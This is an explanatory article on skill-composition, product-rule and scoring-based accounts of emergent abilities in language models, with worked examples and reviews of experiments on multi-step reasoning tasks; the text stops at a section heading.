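# Skill-composition, random-graph and percolation models of emergent abilities in language models

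## Emergent abilities, elementary skills and threshold predictions

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its performance generally improves with more parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), more text and more computation. Some abilities, however, seem to be missing from small or briefly trained models and present in larger or longer-trained ones, often with what looks like a sudden rise in between. Researchers call these emergent abilities. One family of theories explains them as combinations of simpler skills. An arithmetic word problem, for instance, requires several simple skills, and a model that lacks any one of them will usually get the answer wrong. The model's success rate on such problems can therefore stay near zero for a long time while the separate skills improve. These theories use mathematics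 from probability and the study of random networks, and they make different predictions about when an ability should appear.

### What researchers reported as emergent

The term "emergent abilities" in this sense goes back to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose at 68 billion parameters.

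The thresholds depended on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while the later PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion. They suggested better training data and changes in architecture as possible reasons.

Where a jump appears also depends on what one counts as having the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures for three-digit addition from a review by Berti and colleagues: 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. From those figures, most people would place the jump above 13 billion. Wei and colleagues, who looked for the first clear rise above chance, list three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion.

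"Emergent" has other meanings. Krakauer and colleagues point out that some authors use it for any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, such as analogical or legal reasoning, whether or not it arrived suddenly. They want to reserve the word for its sense in complexity science, where a system has an emergent property if a simpler, coarser description of it becomes possible and still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics is such a description of molecules, and emergence in this sense needs no abrupt change. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025) defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Combination theories partly fit this last sense, since they explain an ability of the whole by its parts, but they try to explain why abilities rise with scale or training, which is the sense of "emergent" used here.

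A claim of emergence is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is growing, which questions the test contains and how the test is scored. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes all three in the definition of an ability, partly because all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

### Scaling laws and excess loss

The cross-entropy loss, which training directly reduces, falls very smoothly with scale, even though single abilities seem to jump. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability q to the token that actually comes next, and its loss on that token is −log q. The loss is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it was certain of it. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over a large text. A scaling law is an empirical formula for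 how this average falls as parameters and data grow.

The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they went on to build:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because a sentence can continue in many ways. The term with N is the loss added by using a finite network, and the term with D is the loss added by training it for a finite time on a finite sample. These two terms sum to the excess loss. For a single token, if p is the true distribution over next words and q is the model's, the expected excess loss is the sum over words of p log(p/q).

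The constants come from fitting the formula to training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fit was wrong because the optimiser stopped too early and the published values were rounded too coarsely. They refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from one of the original plots and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With 20 training tokens per parameter, these values give the following.

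| Parameters | Training tokens | Total loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 0.06 |

Between the last two rows the total loss falls by only 4%, while the excess loss falls by more than half.

These figures are illustrative and are not forecasts. The two larger models are well outside the range of the original experiments. The formula is still used, for example in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that although it fits existing runs well, its predictions for much larger runs get worse as the gap in computation widens. The floor E is also uncertain, and the excess loss is sensitive to it. With Hoffmann and colleagues' own unrounded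 constants, the model with 100 billion parameters has an excess loss of 0.20 instead of 0.14, although the two fits differ by only about 3% in total loss. Nobody can measure the excess directly from a body of text, because that would require knowing how unpredictable human writing is.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use the split between total and excess loss to explain why a model's behaviour changes so much when ten times more data changes its loss by only a tiny amount. They argue that most of the loss is unavoidable and that the model's misunderstandings contribute to the excess. Their example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives councilmen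 and demonstrators equal probability has a loss of log 2 on that question, all of it excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common in English, so a model that cannot resolve them incurs excess loss in many places, and halving the excess must remove a good share of such errors.

This explains why a small change in total loss can accompany a large change in behaviour. It does not yet explain a jump, because the excess also shrinks smoothly, and some further step has to turn that smooth decline into an abrupt rise in performance. In six emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where accuracy was still near chance, but this did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

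Combination is one candidate for that step, though there are others. Zhao describes a model in which a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those it needs most often. The total loss is then roughly the summed frequency of the skills it has not yet learned. The network learns each skill suddenly, but the total loss still falls smoothly if there are enough skills and their frequencies are very unequal. Smooth loss is therefore compatible with sudden abilities. But this model assumes that each skill is learned suddenly, whereas combination theories are attempts to derive suddenness from parts that may themselves improve gradually.

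### Skills and texts as a network

An elementary skill is an ability that a theory treats as a basic unit, such as resolving a pronoun or adding two numbers. A composite skill requires several elementary skills. A k-tuple is a set of k elementary skills that the same text or task requires. Theorists choose which skills count as elementary, so adding two-digit numbers could be elementary in one theory and composite in another, with carrying digits as one of its parts.

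Several of the theories describe these relations with a graph, a set of points called nodes with links between pairs of them. A bipartite graph has two kinds of node, and every link joins one node of each kind. In Arora and Goyal's graph, the two kinds are skills and texts, and a text is linked to a skill if understanding the text requires that skill. A small example has three texts and four skills: resolving pronouns, addition, recognising irony and converting units.

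| Text | Skills it needs |
|---|---|
| "Ann had 25 euros when her brother gave her 17 more. How much does she have now?" | pronouns, addition |
| "Tom missed the last train home. He was delighted, of course." | pronouns, irony |
| "One plank is 2 metres long and the other is 85 centimetres. How long are they end to end in centimetres?" | addition, units |

The graph has six links if we treat "they" in the third text as too easy to require a skill. A model that can resolve pronouns and add will handle the text about Ann but fail at the other two. If it then learns to recognise irony, it can immediately handle the text about Tom as well, even though its grasp of pronouns has not changed.

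Four skills form six possible pairs, but the three texts in the example contain only three of them. No text combines irony with addition, so a model that learned from these texts alone would have to combine those skills without having seen an example. The only path from irony to unit conversion runs through the text about Ann, and removing that text would split the graph into two pieces. In some theories, the jump occurs when connections like this one merge scattered pieces into a giant component, a cluster that contains a fixed share of all the nodes however large the graph is.

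The theories all hold that a composite skill stays absent until its parts are in place. They differ on whether "in place" means that each step is reliable enough for a whole chain of steps to succeed, that the model handles enough of the texts that need the skills, or that the skills have become connected. Wei and colleagues had already proposed the natural test, which is to build an artificial task out of known sub-tasks and observe how performance on each one improves with scale and whether together they make the full task possible.

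### Four kinds of prediction

Developers and regulators need to know which abilities are coming so that safeguards are ready in time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has proposed cross-entropy loss as a common measure to inform safety standards across companies. How much a combination theory can contribute depends on exactly what it predicts. Zhao asks that any simplified model "predict a curve, not merely offer an analogy". Such a theory might predict four things about the curve, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

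The weakest claim is that there is a jump, because so many explanations imply it. An all-or-nothing scoring rule can produce a jump, and so can a task with many sequential steps, which Wei and colleagues suggest may need a network with a minimum number of layers. The curve for any finite model can be smooth, so a theory of sharp transitions should predict that the rise occupies a narrower range as the system grows. To test this, one would fix the scoring rule in advance and either train closely spaced models or save one model at many points in training. If the ability then rises gradually, and the rise gets no steeper in larger systems, the prediction is wrong.

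A theory that predicts where the jump falls has to specify a number of parameters, an amount of data, a training time or a level of loss, along with a margin of error and a criterion for having the ability. The theory fails if the ability appears well outside that margin. The prediction has to be made before the measurement, because a theory with a free constant can be fitted to almost any single threshold afterwards. PaLM's success at 62 billion parameters shows how hard this is, because a parameter threshold measured in one family of models did not hold for the next.

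A theory can predict how far a threshold moves when the task changes without predicting where the threshold lies. If a task comes to need six elementary skills instead of three, the theory may predict that the threshold doubles, or that it grows as the square of the number of skills. It can do this because an unknown constant common to both thresholds cancels out of their ratio. A threshold that stayed the same, or changed by a clearly different factor, would refute the theory. The survey by Wei and colleagues includes a rough example. It lists GPT-3's addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters for three-digit numbers and at 175 billion for four to five digits, a difference of about 13 times in training computation. But GPT-3 had no version between those two sizes, so the longer problems could have become possible anywhere in that gap. A real test needs many more models,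 or a task whose difficulty the experimenter can adjust in small steps.

**The order in which abilities appear.** If a composite skill needs its parts, it cannot appear before them. A model that reliably solved the problem about the planks but could not convert metres to centimetres would be a counterexample, provided that it had not memorised the answer or found a shortcut, and that the separate test of unit conversion was no harder than the conversion inside the problem. Passing this test is only weak evidence for any particular theory, because all of the theories predict that parts come first. Pairs of composite skills in which neither contains the other are more informative. A theory might predict that the combination of pronouns and addition appears before the combination of irony and unit conversion, because its parts are more common in the training text. The reverse order, repeated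 across several training runs, would be evidence against that theory.

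## The product rule: multiplying the success rates of the parts

The simplest combination theory multiplies the success rates of a task's steps and needs no network of skills. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n, which is the product rule. Two models lead to a formula of this shape, and people often confuse them. In the execution model, a neural network has the necessary skills but may slip each time it uses one. In the learning model, the neural network lacks some of the skills and cannot do the task until it has learned all of them.

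### Executing a chain of steps

For a task of ten steps, such as adding eleven numbers one after another, the rule gives the success rates in the middle column.

| Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps | Longest task with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 1 step |
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 35% | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 68 steps |

The last column comes from solving p^n = s for n, where s is the desired success rate, which gives n = ln s / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases the longest task a model can complete at least half the time from 68 steps to 692.

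To succeed half the time on a task of n steps, a model needs a per-step accuracy of p = 2^(−1/n), which is 0.5 for one step, 0.933 for ten and 0.993 for a hundred. For long tasks, the allowable error rate per step is about 0.69/n, so doubling the number of steps halves it.

Success rises steeply but smoothly with p, with no threshold. For ten steps, it climbs from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.79 to 0.99. For a hundred steps, the same climb happens between 0.977 and 0.999. Developers cannot set p directly. They add parameters, data or training time, so where the rise appears on those scales depends on how p responds to them.

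### Learning the last missing part

The learning model comes from Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. A composite skill needs n parts. In each time step of training the network has a probability q of learning any given part that it still lacks, and it never forgets one. After t steps a part is still missing with probability (1 − q)^t, so the network has all n parts with probability

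P = [1 − (1 − q)^t]^n

This reaches one half at t = ln(1 − 2^(−1/n)) / ln(1 − q). With q = 0.01, the wait is about 69 steps for one part, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred, so a hundred times as many parts take only about seven times as long. This is because the expected number of missing parts, n(1 − q)^t, shrinks by the same proportion in every step. A network that starts with ten times as many missing parts needs only about 229 more steps here, the time it takes for that number to fall tenfold. For large n, the waiting time therefore grows with the logarithm of n.

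As n grows, the learning curve stays flat for longer before it rises. The rise from 10% to 90% also becomes slightly longer, taking about 219 steps for one part, 296 for ten and 306 for a hundred. Okawa and colleagues describe the curve as much sharper for larger n, but this is true only relative to the length of the flat stretch.

If we write p for 1 − (1 − q)^t, the formula is again p^n, which is probably why the two models are easy to confuse. In the execution model, 35% is the share of attempts in which one network succeeds. In the learning model, a network always fails until it has all ten parts and always succeeds after that, so 35% is the share of training runs that have learned all ten. A single run does jump, but only because the model assumes that each part switches from absent to perfect in one step, and combining the parts just delays the jump.

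### The experiment with image generators

Okawa and colleagues proposed this toy model to explain what they had seen in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in stages. Each image could show a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight classes. The 5,000 training images showed only large red circles and the three classes that differ from them in one property. The network received a three-digit code for the properties it should draw. In every epoch (one pass through the training images), the researchers had it draw 50 images of each class, including the four absent from the training images. Three classifiers checked shape, colour and size, and an image counted as correct only if all three were right.

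The network drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but until about the tenth it strongly favoured red, the majority colour in its training images. Around epoch 20 it began to produce blue in unseen classes one property away from a training class. The small blue triangle, at least two properties away from anything in the training set, appeared suddenly around epoch 40. For this class, the average of the scores for the three properties rose smoothly, whereas their product jumped. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, the classes again appeared in order of their distance from the training set. On photographs of faces, the order held only partly. One unseen class improved before the network had mastered the training classes, which the researchers attribute to an imbalance between men and women in the data.

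These results support the predicted order better than they support the formula. The network learned shape and size early, so for the small blue triangle the product was nearly the same as the accuracy on colour alone, and the jump came mostly from learning colour late. In the toy model, a skill works in every combination once the network has learned it. Colour did not follow this pattern, because the network could draw blue in some combinations at epoch 20 but could not do so in another until epoch 40.

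The timing is also inconclusive. The toy model predicts that combinations at distance two from the training set take 1.8 times as long to learn as those at distance one, while a wait proportional to distance would take twice as long. The reported epochs, "around 20" and "around 40", are too imprecise to distinguish these predictions. Distance three would be more informative (2.3 times against 3), but Okawa and colleagues used the four-property experiment only to check the order of learning, and they judged the match between the formula and their curves by eye. A later mathematical treatment, *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), reproduces the ordering but finds that the loss on unseen combinations can fall in several separate descents, whereas the toy formula allows only one continuous improvement.

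### Where the premises fail

Both models assume that the parts are independent, that they all have the same success rate or learning rate, that mistakes go uncorrected, and that no shortcut bypasses the parts.

The independence of digit errors is doubtful even in ordinary addition. Half the questions in a test of ten-digit sums might involve no carrying. A model might write every digit of those correctly, but in the other half get each digit right independently with probability 0.8. Its average accuracy per digit would be 0.9, so the product rule would predict 35% correct sums. The true figure would be 55%, because all the errors occur in the questions with carrying.

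The corresponding assumption in the learning model is that a network learns all the parts at once, without one slowing another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, each to determine whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even. One task was ten times as frequent as the other. The network made fast progress on the rarer task only after it had finished the common one, and the rarer task took about twice as long in total as the common one, not ten times as long. In their explanation, the two tasks compete for the network's parameter updates, and the one with the stronger training signal gets nearly all of them. The strength of this effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns the training signal into updates. In their simplified model, the effect was robust when the optimiser used only the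 sign of each component of the signal, and absent under plain gradient descent. The effect matters for the waiting time because a network that learned a hundred skills strictly one after another, at an average of 100 steps each, would need about 10,000 steps instead of 495.

Unequal rates have the opposite effect to clustered errors, making a chain less reliable than the rule predicts from the average accuracy. Nine steps with accuracy 0.99 and one with accuracy 0.3 average 0.92, for which the rule gives 44%, but the actual product is 27%. A chain can never be more reliable than its worst step. Likewise, if one of ten parts has q = 0.001 while the others have 0.01, the wait rises from 269 steps to about 700, and the number of easy parts hardly matters. We should also expect rates to be unequal. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) varied the contrast between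 red and blue, and the size difference between large and small objects, in images much like those of the earlier experiment. The greater the visible difference, the sooner the diffusion model learned the property. The paper also found that a network could draw an unseen combination when the researchers intervened on its internal representations, well before it could do so from the normal input, so when a part counts as learned depends on how the network is tested.

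Suppose a model checks its work during a long division. It gets each step right with probability 0.9, notices half of its errors, and retries those steps once with the same accuracy. Its effective accuracy per step is then 0.945, and its success rate on ten steps rises from 35% to 57%. The product rule can still hold if it uses the error rate that remains after checking, but a test of single steps would not reveal that rate. Models can also become less accurate as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues report both this and self-correction in real models, though their derivation makes no allowance for correction. The equivalent problem in the learning model is forgetting, which Okawa and colleagues observed when they gave a trained network additional classes of image and the new ones overwrote properties it had already learned.

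Shortcuts are hardest to rule out in multiple-choice tests. Calculating 47 × 83 seems to need several multiplications and additions, but if only one of the options ends in 1, multiplying 7 by 3 is enough. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), 54 of 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than their component tasks, and the other 22 emerged before at least one component. Some of these 22 may be due to shortcuts, and in others the component test may have been harder than the composite task required. The network may also divide the task differently from a human, in which case the success rates of the textbook steps would be the wrong ones to multiply. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn the digits, carries and comparisons of arithmetic in a different order from the school procedure. The order depended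 on which regularities in the data carried the most information.

### Whether scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the same multiplication to argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. They start from a smooth scaling law. If a network with N parameters has a loss of (c/N)^a on each token of an answer, with constants c and a, it gets a token right with probability exp(−(c/N)^a). An answer of L tokens is entirely correct with probability

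exp(−L(c/N)^a)

This can look like a sudden ability when plotted against model size. The expected number of wrong tokens, in contrast, is L times the error rate per token and declines gradually. They acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent and treat the formula as an approximation.

They tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models showed the familiar jump when an answer counted only if all of it was right. The same answers improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the product rule implies. With many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. A model that gets each of five digits right with probability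 0.3 solves about one problem in 400, so a test with 100 questions will usually give a score of zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, also found consistent improvement in small models that conventional evaluations miss.

How far the threshold moves depends on a. Success reaches 50% at N = c(L/ln 2)^(1/a), so doubling the length of the answer multiplies the required size by 2 if a is 1, by 4 if a is 0.5 and by about 7 if a is 0.35, which is roughly the exponent for parameters in the Chinchilla law. Going from 10% to 90% success requires multiplying the size by 22^(1/a), regardless of the answer's length. That factor is 22 if a is 1 but about 7,000 if a is 0.35, which is too gradual to call a jump. On a logarithmic axis, longer answers move the curve to the right without making it steeper. A smooth scaling law and all-or-nothing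 scoring therefore produce a visible jump only if the loss on the task falls much faster than the loss on text in general.

The formula appears to fit the results for arithmetic. It makes the negative logarithm of accuracy a power law in N. In the figures for three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues repeat, the two smaller models score 1% and 8%. Fitting the power law to those scores gives an exponent of about 0.8 and predicts a score of 72% for the largest model, or between 60% and 83% allowing for rounding in the small percentages. The measured score of 80% is within that range, so the apparent leap is compatible with a smooth curve. However, three points are a weak test, and the formula does not explain why the exponent for arithmetic is so high.

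Schaeffer and colleagues extended the argument to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on it: exact match with the target answer, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each rule, since more jumps will be found under a common rule than a rare one. The product rule also explains little about the multiple-choice grade, because a one-letter answer has no separate parts whose success rates could be multiplied. That score jumps because it has a cut-off, the point where the correct option becomes the most probable. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this to an athlete whose jumping height improves steadily with training,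 while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to near certainty.

### Replies to the scoring argument

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replies that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. He grants that a smooth score would be valuable if it could be used to predict the jump in exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

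Partial credit can also ignore the structure of a task. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by one from the correct answer, 21, so a score that compares digits rates them equally, although 22 is wrong by 1 and 11 is wrong by 10. A smooth curve under a partial-credit score therefore need not mean progress towards the ability. Numerical closeness is not necessarily a better score, because a model that answers 11 has the units digit right, which may be more useful to know when testing whether it is learning to add column by column.

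Du, Zeng and colleagues give the most direct evidence against a pure scoring explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. Performance on eight of the twelve test sets improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of all three sizes stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two sets of exam questions with a continuous score, the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

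Du and colleagues also explain why the Brier score, another continuous score, can mislead. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither knows anything about the questions. Before the turning point, the Brier score improved, but only towards 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappear when measured this way. Du and colleagues reply that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks, though this depends on their assumption about how the published scores were normalised.

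This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every flat stretch, but weaker evidence for sudden leaps, because performance climbed gradually after the turning point. Du and colleagues also did not apply continuous scores to the word problems, which have the most steps to multiply. An average can also stay flat because opposing trends cancel out. According to *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scores on hard questions fall with scale and then rise, while scores on easy questions rise, fall and rise again. The two groups offset each other until the easy questions begin their final rise, a pattern that neither the product rule nor the choice of score predicts.

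### What remains in dispute

For GPT-3's arithmetic, the two sides mostly describe the same facts in different words. Both accept that accuracy per digit improves gradually and that the share of fully correct sums rises steeply. Whether to call this "emergent" depends on whether one is thinking of a user who needs the right total or a forecaster who wants a curve to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They claim only that some reported ones appear to be products of the analysis, and Okawa and colleagues cite them as making an argument similar to their own. A reasoning task in which every step must be right is a real task, so a steep rise in success on it is a real change in what the model can do, even if no single step improved abruptly.

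Researchers disagree about whether the parts always improve gradually. If they do, measuring each part finely enough should show that the composite ability is coming. Some findings suggest that they do not. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports breakthroughs under continuous losses in some training runs and smooth improvement in others that differ only in their random starting point. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities appeared abruptly when a network learned which earlier positions in its input to draw on, and copying that pattern into an earlier version of the network could produce the ability there. The scoring rule cannot explain the effect of copying, because the same rule was used before and after.

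The other open question is whether anyone can use the product rule to forecast an ability before it appears. Such a forecast requires a list of the steps and an estimate of how each step's accuracy will grow. As Barak points out, people often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it.

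## Whether the product rule holds in real language models

To test the product rule, researchers measure a model's success rate on each part of a task, multiply the rates and compare the product with the model's success rate on the whole task. They have tried this with pairs of school maths questions, chains of dozens of simple calculations, and long jobs for agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools in a loop. The product is often wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

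### Two questions in a row

The simplest test of the product rule combines two questions. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, built 1,200 pairs of questions from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, so that the answer to the first question became a number in the second. Under the product rule, a model's success rate on the pairs should equal its rate on the first questions alone times its rate on the second questions alone.

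The models came from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and dated from 2024 or earlier. Most scored lower on the pairs of questions than the product rule predicts, and the shortfall was largest in small and cheap models. In four families, Hosseini and colleagues compared an expensive model with a cheaper one that did about as well, or slightly worse, on single questions. The cheaper model's shortfall on pairs was 2 to 12 times as large. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics solved over 80% of a set of competition problems but less than 60% of these pairs of school questions.

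A few unusually hard pairs probably don't explain this. The researchers chose the partners so that the new answer would be a whole number of ordinary size, not for difficulty, so hard questions should be spread over the pairs roughly at random. The product rule should then hold approximately, unless the two questions interfere with each other.

The two questions in a pair do interfere with each other. Several models failed the first question more often when a second one followed it, typically because they overlooked a detail such as "per month". Models that had answered the first question correctly failed the second more often than when it stood alone. Putting an unrelated question first did little harm, so the difficulty seems to lie in using the earlier answer. Small models also gained more than large ones from writing their solution as a Python program, which carries the first answer over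 automatically. Solving a pair therefore also requires carrying the first answer into the second question, which testing the two questions separately can't measure.

In one experiment, they trained a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters on solutions to GSM8K questions. Its score on single questions kept rising over 400 training steps, but its score on pairs rose for about 100 steps and then fell. This conflicts with the product rule, under which the score on pairs cannot fall while the score on single questions rises.

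Questions that need two skills at once, such as those in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), allow a looser test of the product rule than chained pairs do, because a solution may interweave the two skills, leaving no separate parts to score.

A list of a task's parts can also be incomplete in harder mathematics. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) divides problems into milestones and tests models on each one. For every model, the largest group of failures consisted of problems whose milestones the model could handle but which it could not solve as a whole, even when given a plan and the milestone answers. This group made up 33% to 48% of the problem families, depending on the model. Since supplying the milestone answers did not help, these problems must require something beyond the listed milestones.

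### The Korean benchmark

In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) looked for the cause of a sudden rise in scores on questions that take up to seven reasoning steps. Their 100 questions concern Korean holidays, calendars, forms of address and zodiac signs. One asks for the lunar date three days after a birthday that someone mentioned on a certain holiday. Of the 20 models tested, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations solved almost none of the questions. Above that level, scores rose sharply, reaching 45% for OpenAI's o1.

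They then scored the steps separately. For each step, they fitted a straight line to the results of all but the five largest models and extended it to those five. The lines predicted the larger models' scores on every intermediate step but not on the last, even though the last step of the zodiac questions is only a simple division. Son and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain and that the jump is not a new ability.

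That is a hypothesis, since they did not compare the product of the step scores with the final score. It also doesn't fully fit their result. If the score for each step includes the effect of earlier mistakes, the curves should bend a little more at every step instead of only at the end. If it doesn't, an easy division should have been as predictable as the steps before it.

### Long chains of easy steps

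Sinha and colleagues tested much longer chains. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number, and in every turn named one word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task needed no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, answering without written reasoning, were almost always right in the first turn. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have about a 50% chance of completing 68 turns without a mistake, but for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

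To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, although models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell, even in larger models.

When one mistake makes later mistakes more likely, a model completes more runs without error than the product rule predicts from its average step accuracy. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the first mistake already fails the run, so further mistakes lower only the average used in the rule. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.95 until its first mistake and with probability 0.5 after it. It completes 60% of its runs without a mistake. Its average accuracy per step, including the steps after a mistake, is 0.86, and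 from that figure the rule predicts only 22%. This effect therefore can't explain why the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment fell short of the product. They must have become less accurate while their runs were still free of mistakes.

Models that reason before they answer did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record of earlier answers was correct or full of errors. When all the additions were given in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in 2025 at the required accuracy of 80%. Under the product rule, that corresponds to about one mistake in ten thousand steps.

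Longer tasks can still make a reasoning model less accurate. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B chains of calculations in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three more experiments on new chains gave the same result. One used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96.

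The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the loss in Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, they caused about half of the loss.

Zhao also compared the two halves of the long task. If the model were as reliable on the second 24 steps as on the first, each chain's chance of 48 correct steps would be the square of its chance of 24. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, the actual chance averaged 50 to 63 percentage points below that square. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model was about as reliable as in an ordinary 24-step task. Testing the halves separately and multiplying the results would therefore have greatly overestimated the model's reliability on the whole task.

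*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that success follows the rule. In 28 of 36 combinations of nine models and four tasks, a curve of the form p^n fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But Mittal estimated p from the same curve, so the result supports the curve's shape without showing that separately measured parts predict success.

In the most realistic of the four tasks, an agent follows a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time, and success may not even fall in the way the product rule predicts. Under the rule, doubling the number of links should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the chains with eight links, so the rule predicts 76% for sixteen, but the model completed only 13%. For DeepSeek-V3, the rule predicts 45% and the result was 27%. Individual figures are unreliable, however. All of them are close to multiples of one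 fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each, and Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7% to 33% between four links and sixteen, although adding links can never raise the success rate under the rule.

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. These averages appear to include steps that came after a mistake, so they do not show that a first mistake becomes more likely as a run goes on.

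Mittal and Zhao disagree about what makes long tasks hard. Mittal attributes the difficulty to the number of steps rather than the length of the text, because agents did worse when they could see less of their history. But shortening the history also removes the agent's own earlier work, which it may need, so this result is compatible with Zhao's finding that a longer prompt makes the same steps harder.

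### Chains that beat the product

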